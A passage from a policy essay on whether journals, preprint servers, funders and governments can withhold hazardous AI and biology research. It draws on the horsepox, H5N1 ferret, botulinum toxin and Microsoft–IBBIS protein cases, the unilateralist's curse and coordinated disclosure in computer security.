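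Withholding alignment methods would do little about this. Ball and Hackemann worry most about governments and the developers of large AI models, who have their own experts and would be hard to keep out of an infohazard journal. They call for competition between providers, better audits and public education rather than an end to alignment research. In slides about the paper, they also ask researchers for "sincere engagement" with dual use in their ethics and impact statements.

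The award does not show that admitting a risk is safe for an ordinary author. The winning paper was a position paper, and its contribution was to argue that the danger existed. It also criticised methods that a whole field uses, so reviewers did not have to excuse a danger in any new result. A doctoral student who writes that her own new training method would be ideal for a dictatorship risks having reviewers count that against her work.

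Companies can gain from warnings too. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. The warning may be true, but outsiders cannot easily check how dangerous or powerful the model is, so they may be unable to tell an honest warning from an advertisement. A title-only register would make such claims easier to make, because an entry suggests that a result is both important and dangerous before anyone has read it.

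If the register relied on authors to declare their own results hazardous, some would submit harmless results to look important, while others with dangerous results would stay away if they had more to gain from ordinary publication. Confidential reviewers could reject the exaggerated entries but would never see the papers that weren't submitted. Even a journal that screened every submission could not keep the hazardous ones from being published, because an author who disagreed with the editor could withdraw the paper and post it as a preprint the same day.

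## What stops a refused paper from appearing elsewhere?

A journal that refuses a hazardous paper keeps it out of that journal only. How much the refusal limits the paper's spread depends on whether other journals also refuse it and whether the authors can publish it without a journal.

### The horsepox paper

In July 2017, the press reported that David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta had recreated horsepox, a virus that seems to have disappeared from nature. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before it was eradicated in 1980. Critics feared that the work would help someone bring smallpox back. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, two journals had already turned the paper down, and Evans was struggling to decide how much detail to include in the next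 submission.

The article did not name the journals or give their reasons. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) says that other journals had refused the paper at least partly because of the biosecurity risks. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* recounts that opponents also wrote to journals urging them not to publish it. Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) predicted that the paper would probably be published anyway, and argued that journal editors should not be solely responsible for such decisions.

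*PLOS ONE* published the paper on 19 January 2018. Under its policy on dual-use research, the journal's publisher, PLOS, had asked a committee of its own editors and outside experts whether the study might provide new information for constructing a smallpox virus. The committee concluded that the study did not specifically do this, because it used methods that other researchers had already applied to other viruses. The members agreed unanimously that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks.

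Pandora Report called this assessment "woefully insufficient". It argued that Evans's team had overcome several obstacles for the first time, that the United States already had a safer smallpox vaccine, and that the committee should show the evidence behind its judgement. Evans replied in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that people in the field already knew everything the paper described. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) added that they had obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper, and had used the agencies' comments to guide the final version. Noyce and Evans wanted governments to regulate dangerous viruses rather than the techniques for making them.

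Before publication, Evans had said that knowledgeable people could repeat the work without detailed instructions, and that nobody else should attempt it. This leaves out the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could follow a method but not invent it. The experts disagreed about how much the paper would help them, so the case does not prove that the third journal was wrong to publish it. But the paper appeared about six months after the press reported the two refusals, and neither of the first two journals could stop it.

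### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several editors can each publish a paper, and each wants only what is best for the public. If they all follow their own judgement, hazardous papers will appear too often, because it takes only one editor who underestimates the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016) began *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner has bid more than anybody else thought the item was worth and may well have paid too much.

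If ten journals each have a 20% chance of accepting a hazardous paper and decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that at least one accepts it is therefore about 89%. To bring that down to the 20% risk of a single journal, each would have to reduce its chance of accepting the paper to about 2.2%. A careful editor therefore has to consider how many other editors could make the same mistake.

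In practice, journals' decisions are correlated, because they judge the same paper, often with advice from the same few experts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the paper contains something so dangerous that every editor would reject it, and that otherwise each journal accepts it with probability 0.4. Each journal's overall probability of accepting the paper is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one accepts it falls to about 50%.

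Authors can further raise their odds of acceptance by choosing sympathetic journals and revising the paper after each refusal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute complained of researchers who make quick, minor changes to a rejected paper and send it to one conference after another until one accepts it. Each refusal still delays publication. If each journal had a 0.2 probability of accepting the paper, an author who kept trying would need five submissions on average, and at four months each, the paper would come out after an average of 20 months. Defenders could use that time if they knew about the problem.

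Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone. How well it would work for journals depends on how they combined their opinions. The table compares four rules for combining the opinions of ten journals. It assumes that each journal would accept a hazardous paper with probability 0.2 and a harmless one with probability 0.8, that the journals decide independently, and that none refuses a paper for poor quality.

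| Rule | Hazardous paper appears | Harmless paper appears |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptance is enough | 89% | Almost always |
| The first journal's decision binds the rest | 20% | 80% |
| At least six journals must accept | 0.6% | 97% |
| All ten must accept | 1 in 10 million | 11% |

Requiring acceptance from six of the ten sets of editors works well for both papers, but all ten would have to read every hazardous paper, and any of them could leak it. Requiring all ten to accept gives the most pessimistic editor a veto and suppresses most of the harmless papers too.

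*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects to the whole principle, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. The freedom to try another journal also allows good papers to be published after bad editors reject them. This argument is strong for ordinary research, where a mistaken acceptance does limited harm and later work can correct it. It is weaker for a complete recipe for misuse, because later work cannot undo its publication.

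All of these rules depend on authors needing a journal, but authors can post a preprint with almost nobody's consent. arXiv's moderators do not check for hazards, and an author they turn away can put the paper on a personal website. If a paper has five authors, each with a copy, the one most optimistic about its safety can release it without the others' agreement.

### Could journals warn each other?

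A list of refused papers would be the simplest way to warn other editors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed a public one, which might include each paper's subfield and its authors' institution. Attackers would learn from those details where to look and whom to approach.

Publicity was already a concern in the horsepox case. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Scientific American that he worried less about the work itself than about the world learning of it, since articles would reach people who might never have thought of misusing it. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, made a similar point about the media coverage after publication, which spelled out the implications of the published methods. A public list would regularly give journalists such stories.

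A private list would avoid this, but editors normally promise authors to keep submissions confidential. That promise already bars them from warning a colleague at another journal that a dangerous paper may be submitted there. But it also protects authors from the theft of their ideas and lets another journal judge a refused paper afresh. Publishers could ask authors to agree to an exception for hazards when they submit. Some authors would then choose a journal outside the scheme, and one overcautious editor could damage a paper's chances at every journal within it.

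Journals might split each refused paper into overlapping runs of eight words, share a hash of each run instead of the paper, and look for matches in new submissions. A single hash of the whole file wouldn't work, because authors revise their papers between submissions. Esvelt proposed a related technique for companies that make DNA, which would check orders for hazardous sequences without revealing the orders. Hashing runs of words would catch resubmissions that reused the text, but not an author who rewrote the text and kept the method. Outsiders who obtained the hashes could also test whether a phrase they suspected was among them.

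Publishers also have reason to compare manuscripts to catch authors who submit one paper to two journals at once. Software can do this by looking for overlapping text among the papers under review. But an author who waits for a refusal before submitting elsewhere has broken no rule. To stop hazardous papers with such software, publishers would have to keep the ones they refused, mark them as hazardous and let other publishers' systems search them. That would create another archive worth stealing, without the secure storage that an infohazard journal would need.

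The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested that authors themselves declare where they had submitted a paper before, why it was rejected and what they had changed. The new journal could retract the paper if the declaration proved false, but people would already have read it. An honest declaration may also prejudice reviewers against a paper that the first editor was wrong to refuse. But this measure takes the least work of those described here and requires no list. A declaration would have given PLOS's committee the earlier editors' objections, if the committee did not already have them.

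### Could preprint servers screen for hazards?

arXiv could refuse hazardous AI papers, as some biology servers have promised to do with pathogen studies. Its refusal would matter more than any one journal's, because so many AI researchers post and look for papers there.

Screening is difficult because hazardous papers are probably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one submission in 10,000 is seriously hazardous, and that a quick check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 submissions, the check would flag about 100 harmless papers and, usually, the hazardous one. If an expert then took a week over each flagged paper, about 100 harmless papers would be delayed, and some of their authors would fear that a rival would publish first. The check would still miss one hazardous paper in ten. These delays and misses might be acceptable when screening for complete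 recipes for misuse, but the error rates would be much worse for acceleration hazards, where experts seldom agree on which papers to flag.

A server also controls only its own site, so an author it refuses could post the paper on another server, a code-sharing site, or social media. Biology's main server could therefore delay a paper and reduce its audience but not keep it private, and the same would be true of arXiv. Screening works best on authors who had not noticed the danger and are glad to be told.

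### Funders, employers and export officials

Funders can set conditions before a researcher has anything to publish. The US government did this for dual-use research, but its rules did not cover privately funded work or work outside the country, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, explained in *Risky Business*. The rules would probably not have applied to the horsepox work even if it had been federally funded and done in an American laboratory, because horsepox was not on the list of agents they covered.

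The people who could influence the horsepox team did not want to stop it. The pharmaceutical company Tonix paid for the research because it wanted a new smallpox vaccine, and the university approved the work. Lipsitch expected such cases to become harder to control as dangerous research became cheaper, because governments have more legal power over work they pay for.

A private funder could still write a publication rule into a grant. It might, for example, require a committee's approval before publication and hold back the last payment until then. Researchers who still need the money will accept terms that they would reject after making a discovery. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) similarly recommends anticipating hazards before the work begins. But results are hard to predict, and a researcher may value a famous paper more than the final payment.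 A student who finds a hazardous method on a rented computer may also have no grant to attach such a rule to.

AI companies can require approval for every paper their staff write, dismiss an employee who ignores the rule, and go to court to protect confidential information. These powers don't prevent publication when the company itself wants to publish, or when former employees rebuild the result elsewhere from general knowledge. Universities are employers too, but they are much less likely to use such powers because academic freedom includes choosing what to publish.

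Export law carries heavier penalties than a journal or an employer could impose. Some governments treat sending certain technical information abroad as an export that needs a licence, and the Dutch government applied this to a bird flu paper. Such laws cover particular technologies, so a new AI method may fall outside them. Officials also have to learn of the paper before its authors post it, because there may be nothing left to license if the law exempts information that is already public. An international team could try to avoid the licence requirement by letting a co-author in a more permissive country submit the paper, though this could be illegal if the others had to send the method abroad.

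### Would colleagues punish the authors?

A scientific society could expel a member who published a refused paper, and a conference could bar the authors for some years. Voluntary restraint sometimes works too, as when some American cryptographers submitted papers for government review in the 1980s. Penalties require more agreement than voluntary restraint does, because colleagues must believe that publishing was wrong and not just risky.

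Biologists disagreed about the horsepox work, and a profession can hardly punish people for breaking a norm that its members are still asking for. Evans himself sat on a World Health Organization committee that reviewed proposals for smallpox research, and he had told it for years that such work was possible. In October 2018 *PLOS Pathogens* printed four opinions on the case, introduced by Coyne (2018) in *Horsepox*. Two of the original paper's authors wrote one, the editor who had handled it for *PLOS ONE* wrote another, and the other two came from Esvelt and from Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the purported benefits did not justify the risks and asked for a new norm on experiments that increase the risk of a pandemic.

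AI researchers have even less agreement to draw on, particularly about acceleration. They have protested against individual papers. In 2020, they pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper on a method that supposedly predicted criminality from people's faces. They objected that the work was biased and flawed, and critics could explain those problems in public without making it more harmful. If a paper is dangerous because its method works, a public campaign against it would draw attention to the method.

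Punishment also comes after the information is out, so it can only deter future authors. It would deter a doctoral student who hopes for an academic career, but not someone who posts anonymously or is about to leave the field.

### Could a register take back its credit?

A title-only register could make authors promise not to publish before the review date, and cancel their credit if they did. Suppose publishing alone is worth 10 points to an author, as in the earlier example of two competing groups, and a register entry is worth 6. Without a penalty, the author could register the result for 6 points and then publish it for up to 10 more. If early publication cancels the entry, the author has to choose, and publishing is still worth more. Cancelling the entry prevents authors from collecting both rewards, but it keeps the paper unpublished only if the entry is worth more than publication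 or the author's concern about the harm makes up the 4-point difference.

An author who publishes early can still prove priority after the register has crossed out the entry, because other people will have copies of the hash and the date. But the register can withdraw its endorsement, including any statement that the authors kept to the agreement. An infohazard journal can withdraw more, because its reviewers have also vouched for the paper's quality, and a hiring committee may have relied on that.

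Somebody would also have to decide whether the authors had broken their promise. A careless reviewer might have leaked the paper, or a rival might have, perhaps to deny the authors credit. Whoever runs the register should therefore cancel an entry only when there is evidence against the authors, and should release them from the promise once someone else publishes the same result.

None of this binds an author who never registered, or one who has no credit to lose because a journal refused the paper. If reviewers found the paper sound and objected only to the hazard, the journal could certify that when it refused the paper and help the authors register the result, which would give them a reason to stop looking for another publisher. The two journals that turned down the horsepox paper had little reason to offer this, because no register existed and they had no obligation to find the authors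 another form of credit.

### A black market for AI research?

Stricter rules might create what the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called a "black market" for research, in which authors publicise rejected work in other ways, without the criticism it would have received in a journal. This could make the work more dangerous, and a journal that refused it would have less influence over what the authors did next.

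The Institute gave two replies to its own warning. The first was that most people able to produce innovative AI research work for universities or companies and need respected publications to advance their careers, so they would gain little by releasing a refused paper on their own. The second was that a refused paper would attract much less attention than one endorsed by a well-known journal. Readers tend to trust reviewed work, and journalists are more likely to report it.

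The reply about careers is weak in fields where preprints are the norm, because posting one gives authors readers and a dated claim to priority without an editor's approval. The Institute itself noted that journalists had covered dubious AI research from preprint servers and low-quality journals. A paper might get more coverage if people believe a journal has suppressed it.

The reply about attention is still partly right, because people who are not looking for a paper are less likely to see it if it is hard to find. Suppose ten people would misuse a method if they read it in a leading journal, and three of them search for such methods constantly. If the paper appears only on an obscure website, those three may still find it, but the other seven probably will not. The refusal would then prevent most of the misuse, even though the method is not secret. This benefit is smaller if the three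 are also the most capable attackers, and it will shrink as AI tools make obscure papers easier to find.

Losing expert criticism is a real drawback, but a journal can keep reviewing a paper it refuses to print. The editor could send the authors the reviewers' corrections and, with the authors' agreement, pass the result to people who can build a defence. Authors who expect this treatment would have less reason to avoid journals. If they post the paper anyway, the editor's best response may be to say nothing in public, because announcing that the journal refused it as too dangerous would draw readers to it.

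## What happened when biologists withheld details?

A journal can publish a hazardous paper's finding without the details, rather than reject the paper or print it in full. Biologists tried to do this with bird flu in 2011 and did it with a botulinum toxin in 2013. In 2025, a group led by Microsoft published a paper on AI-designed proteins and gave the sensitive parts to an outside organisation. In each case, some people outside the research team had good reason to want the details.

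### An advisory board changes its mind

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each wrote a paper about altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work, and the government asked an independent committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to examine both papers before publication.

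On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board had advised the journals to print the general conclusions but not the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. NIH added that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the NIH statement.

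Board members wrote in *Science* that their recommendation was unanimous and the first of its kind in the life sciences. They thought the public would benefit from the basic result, because governments could prepare for a virus that might also evolve in nature, but that the methods could help someone build one. The journals postponed publication, and flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their experiments.

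In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened versions of the two papers under tight security. They agreed that leaving out the details was "not viable" for these papers. Some participants pointed out that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new. There was also no system for getting the details to the laboratories that look for dangerous strains. To build one, governments would have had to agree on who qualified for access, who decided, how to keep the details confidential and who was liable if they leaked. The participants did not think this could happen quickly enough.

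The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future. New information from the field also suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. Other countries might also cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be hiding information that could protect their people.

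The six dissenters judged Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that health officials could make much use of it soon, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Part of the dispute was factual. The majority did not think the paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals, and said that any information enabling someone to build one should stay out of the published version. The minority thought the paper already described such a virus. Both sides had read the whole manuscript, questioned its author and received a classified briefing, and they still disagreed. The reviewers of an infohazard journal will sometimes disagree too, so the journal will need a rule for handling those disagreements.

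In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins said the government accepted the majority's advice. Both papers came out in full in May and June (CIDRAP, *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*), about half a year after the board first asked for cuts.

### Why nobody could share the missing parts

The board's written findings call a system for controlled access a "critical need" but do not list the lack of one among the reasons for publishing. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) gives this lack more weight. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the government had led members to understand they could recommend sharing the details with people who needed them. By March, officials were telling the board that legal and security obstacles made this impossible. The remaining options seemed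 to be full publication or none, which was a big reason some who had wanted cuts now favoured publishing everything.

Export control laws were one obstacle. Basic research is normally exempt in the United States, but only while researchers share their results openly. When the two teams reluctantly agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption and could no longer discuss the work freely with foreign colleagues. Even the board had to obtain American and Dutch licences before foreign experts at its March meeting could read the revised papers. Those experts received paper copies and had to return them.

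An infohazard journal could run into the same problem. If a paper concerned a technology covered by export law, restricting it to vetted readers might itself make it subject to export controls, and the journal might need a licence for each foreign reviewer. The meetings in Geneva and the United States showed that a small group can read a dangerous paper under supervision. That is enough for reviewing it, but a laboratory that monitors flu needs to keep the details and compare them with new samples for years.

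The board urged the government to build a controlled-access system quickly, because it expected more such findings "in the very near future". About 18 months later, in the botulinum case, the researchers decided for themselves who could see the details.

### The Dutch export licence

American approval was not enough for Fouchier, because he worked in the Netherlands. The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which thought an export licence was the only tool it had, according to slides on the case from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Fouchier and his lawyers believed that the law exempted his work as basic research. He told NPR, in a report carried by WRVO, that he had not yet sent *Science* his revised paper because of export control. The Dutch government had to act before he submitted it, because once the American journal had the paper, it would have a constitutional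 right to print it.

Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). His employer went to court to establish that scientists do not need a licence to publish research, but a district court ruled for the government in September 2013. Under that ruling, similar Dutch studies would also have needed a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

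An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 (in June according to UNODA, in July according to Arms Control Law). It held that nothing was left to decide, because Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it, and that the lower court should not have taken the case. The appeal therefore did not settle whether a government may require a licence for publishing basic research. To get an answer, a scientist would have to refuse to apply and risk prosecution, or apply and be turned down.

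The licence delayed Fouchier's paper but did not remove anything from it. Dutch officials could step in before publication only because Fouchier had announced his results at a conference in Malta and the American review had made them famous.

### A toxin without an antidote

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what appeared to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in 40 years. Botulinum toxin causes paralysis and is among the most poisonous substances known. The researchers, most of whom worked for the California Department of Public Health, had discovered the new type in a case of infant botulism. They believed that none of the antitoxins for the seven known types would work against it, so they withheld its genetic sequence to stop anyone from making it before an antitoxin was available, as CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold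 genetic details* reported.

The journal normally required authors to make sequences public, but it waived the rule. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had been redacted for security reasons. The papers at the center of the bird flu debate had come close to being redacted, but they appeared in full.

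David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, told Branswell, who covered the case for *Scientific American*, that the discovery was important enough that other scientists should know about it. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Fouchier, who by then had experience with such cases, asked why the researchers had not waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. Waiting would have avoided telling potential attackers that a toxin without an antidote existed, but doctors who saw another case in the meantime would not have recognized it.

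The government's part in the decision is unclear. Stephen Arnon, who led the research, said that his team made the decision after consulting the US government, according to Medical Xpress' *US researchers withhold data in botulism study* (2013). Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, a letter to the journal, denied that there had been any recommendation to withhold the sequence or any condition on publication. Both could be true, since the officials consulted may not have advised secrecy. A signed public entry like those Navaie's code requires would at least have shown who took responsibility.

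### Who could test the alarm?

The toxin researcher Andreas Rummel asked Arnon for the sequence, but Arnon gave him none of it (KNKX, 2014). Arnon suggested that he search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin, which Rummel took to mean that Iranian scientists might use the information to make a weapon. Rummel objected that even part of the sequence would have improved diagnosis around the world, because laboratory tests could not otherwise identify patients poisoned by the new toxin.

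Johnson (2014) also wrote to the journal, calling the toxin a "purported" new type. He had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years in a laboratory approved for the most tightly regulated agents, and had a plan for managing dual-use risks. There was no system for vetting researchers like him, though any reasonable one would have admitted them.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's own public health agency, waited two years for the bacteria that produced the toxin. Its scientists then found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised the toxin, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded*. Researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin concluded in the same journal that the toxin was less of a threat than the first papers had suggested, CIDRAP reported.

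The journal had meant to release the sequence once there was an antitoxin, and there had been one all along. Nobody outside the original team could establish this without the toxin, and that lack of access delayed correction of the claim about danger used to justify the secrecy. The strongest complaint against secrecy in biosecurity is that the people who say something is too dangerous to share also control the evidence, so everyone else has to trust them.

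Publishing the sequence might not have solved the problem, because the CDC was waiting for the bacteria themselves. An infohazard journal that held only the paper would have had the same problem. To let others test a claim that an AI model is dangerous, the journal would need access to the model as well as the written methods. The California researchers, or the journal that published them, made a mistake by restricting the information without arranging for someone independent to test the danger promptly. The case does not show that the researchers were wrong to be cautious when they published, since two years of secrecy might have looked well judged if the stockpiled antitoxin had failed.

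The bird flu case went better in this respect. Outside experts read the full papers within two months of the announcement, and their questions prompted clarifications that helped change the majority's mind. In both cases, further examination made the hazard look smaller, although six members of the advisory board remained unconvinced about Fouchier's paper. But when experts check an alarm in private and find it justified, they have good reason to keep quiet, so the public mostly hears about alarms that looked less serious after examination. These cases therefore don't show that biologists usually exaggerate.

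### An outside organisation holds the data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. Researchers led by Microsoft found in computer simulations that the software might miss most AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how the team then worked discreetly for ten months on a fix and distributed it to DNA companies around the world. *Science* published the team's paper on 2 October 2025.

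The people who could fix the weakness therefore had the details long before the public heard of it. Some had helped to write the paper. The contributors named in Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* include employees of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. This arrangement did best in the invented example of exposure.

Publishing still posed a problem, because other scientists would want the data and code to check the results. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the solution. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls access to the sensitive material. The system has several parts:

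- Tiers: IBBIS sorts the material by how hazardous it is, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
- Vetting: applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review each request.
- Conditions: approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.
- Funding: Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.
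- Changes over time: IBBIS can open material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

This answers several of the questions that the WHO's experts could not resolve in 2012, including who decides and how applicants get the material. It also takes the decision away from the authors, who made it themselves in the botulinum case. But IBBIS is not entirely independent of this project's authors. One of its employees contributed to the project, and Microsoft supplied the money. Because the money is an endowment rather than a series of annual grants, Microsoft cannot threaten to stop paying if it dislikes a decision. A critic whom IBBIS turned down might still want to appeal to someone with no connection to the project.

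Microsoft described the system when it was new, so its account cannot show how well the system works in practice. To help show this, IBBIS could publish yearly figures on how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long applicants wait, without revealing anything hazardous. If almost nobody applied, that would suggest either that the open part of the paper was enough for most readers or that the application process discouraged them.

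The table compares the three cases.

| Case | Who held the details | Who could get them | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | The authors, the journals and US officials | The advisory board and invited experts, who read them under supervision | About half a year, until both papers came out in full |
| Botulinum toxin | The California researchers | Whoever the researchers chose; they refused at least one specialist | The CDC waited two years for the bacteria |
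| AI-designed proteins | IBBIS | Applicants approved by its reviewers | No fixed end; IBBIS can open material as the risk falls |

The IBBIS system looks like the best model for an infohazard journal, but it dealt with the easiest case. A fix existed, a fairly small group of companies needed it, and the researchers had ten months to prepare before anyone outside knew. The bird flu experts had to design a system for laboratories worldwide after newspapers had reported the discovery. An arrangement like IBBIS's might have helped more with the botulinum toxin. Rummel and Johnson could at least have applied to someone other than their rivals, and a reviewer might have insisted on an early test of the antitoxin.

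### Restricting data before AI models learn from it

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article published in *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose restricting data instead of papers. AI models learn biology from large collections of sequences and measurements, and their abilities depend partly on the data used to train them. The proposal would limit access to the small part of new pathogen data most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities. A five-level scale would sort data by how much they could contribute to such abilities, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

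The article has 12 authors, including Imperiale, who had sat on the bird flu board, and Inglesby, who called for a new norm after the horsepox paper. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but they had endorsed a more general appeal for controls on data to prevent the use of AI for purposes such as making biological weapons. The appeal followed a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had discussed the risks of altering DNA. Someone could support the appeal and still think that the framework's five levels are in the wrong places.

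The proposal covers only new data because, as Axios noted, nobody can recall data from the open internet. It would treat the restricted data somewhat like sensitive health records, which researchers can already use under controlled conditions. Hospitals and universities have years of experience checking applicants and keeping those records secure, which helps answer some of the practical questions from 2012. But a leak of pathogen data could harm anyone, while a leak of health records usually harms the patients in them.

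Restricting data may work better against AI models than withholding a method does against people. A person needs to see a method only once, while training a model typically takes a lot of data, so a small leak would do less damage. The benefit will be small if models can learn the same abilities from data already public, or if laboratories in other countries keep publishing new data. Restrictions could also slow down people developing vaccines and tests, unless they get access quickly.

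Others would restrict the AI tools themselves. In a January 2026 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello recommend deciding who may use a biological AI tool based on the tool's risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this approach with the data proposal. The two approaches correspond to a publication's model weights and its data. A developer who released the weights of a model trained on restricted data would undo much of the protection gained by restricting the data.

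### US policy now starts with the funding

The US government published the replacement for its policy on dual-use research on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. One of the seven is recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, so a virus's absence from a list would no longer exempt a federally funded project like the horsepox one from scrutiny. The policy also prohibits funding for biological research in certain foreign countries or with certain foreign institutions and people.

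An agency cannot fund a project that might produce such a result until a new independent body has reviewed it. Researchers have to state in writing whether their proposal qualifies, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant work that others pay for. Under the policy, institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures, but failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

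The rules on publication are much weaker. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and a project's safety plan may include telling journals about the research before submitting a paper. Editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly, but are not required to. The policy does not create the system for sharing sensitive results that the advisory board requested in 2012. However, it includes information hazards among the possible consequences of research, so a reviewer could object to a project because of what it would reveal.

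The advisory board had also argued in 2012 that institutions should deal with such problems before a manuscript exists. The new policy takes that advice further. If nobody does the experiment, there are no details to withhold and no researcher loses credit for a finished result, but nobody benefits from the research either. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that limiting carefully regulated work will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Funding rules also cannot anticipate every discovery. No grant reviewer could have foreseen the botulinum toxin, which turned up in a sick baby.

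Much of the policy has not yet taken effect. Agencies have until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, and the institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The May 2025 executive order's suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work remains in force.

The ban does not cover purely computational biology unless the work involves one of the restricted foreign countries, institutions or people. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The Microsoft project was done entirely on computers, so a similar American project could proceed without this review. Its researchers would have to notice the hazard themselves and find someone to hold the details.

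## What does delayed disclosure in computer security show?

Computer security researchers regularly publish findings that could help criminals. Most practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually by a deadline. Microsoft's team did much the same with its protein designs. The practice is routine in computer security, and there are records of how long the repairs took.

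### From private report to public credit

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software that opens photos on a phone. She privately sends a technical description to the vendor (the company that makes the software) or to the volunteers who maintain it. She can also go through a coordinator such as CERT, which contacts the vendor privately, as TechTarget's *What is a vulnerability disclosure and why is it important?* explains. The vendor writes a patch to fix the flaw and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes the details under her own name, and many vendors also pay a reward.

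The best-known timetable comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the rule the team followed from 2021 until November 2026. Vendors had 90 days to release a patch. If they did, the team published the details 30 days after the patch came out, so a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If no patch had appeared by day 90, the team published anyway, though it could allow 14 extra days when a patch was nearly ready.

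A wait of three or four months does a researcher little harm. Even a doctoral student with a single result would usually publish it before applying for a job. Hazardous AI results might have to stay closed for years, and people in computer security have far less experience with delays that long. Google has extended Project Zero's deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. The longest wait in those cases was 216 days from report to publication, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

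### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

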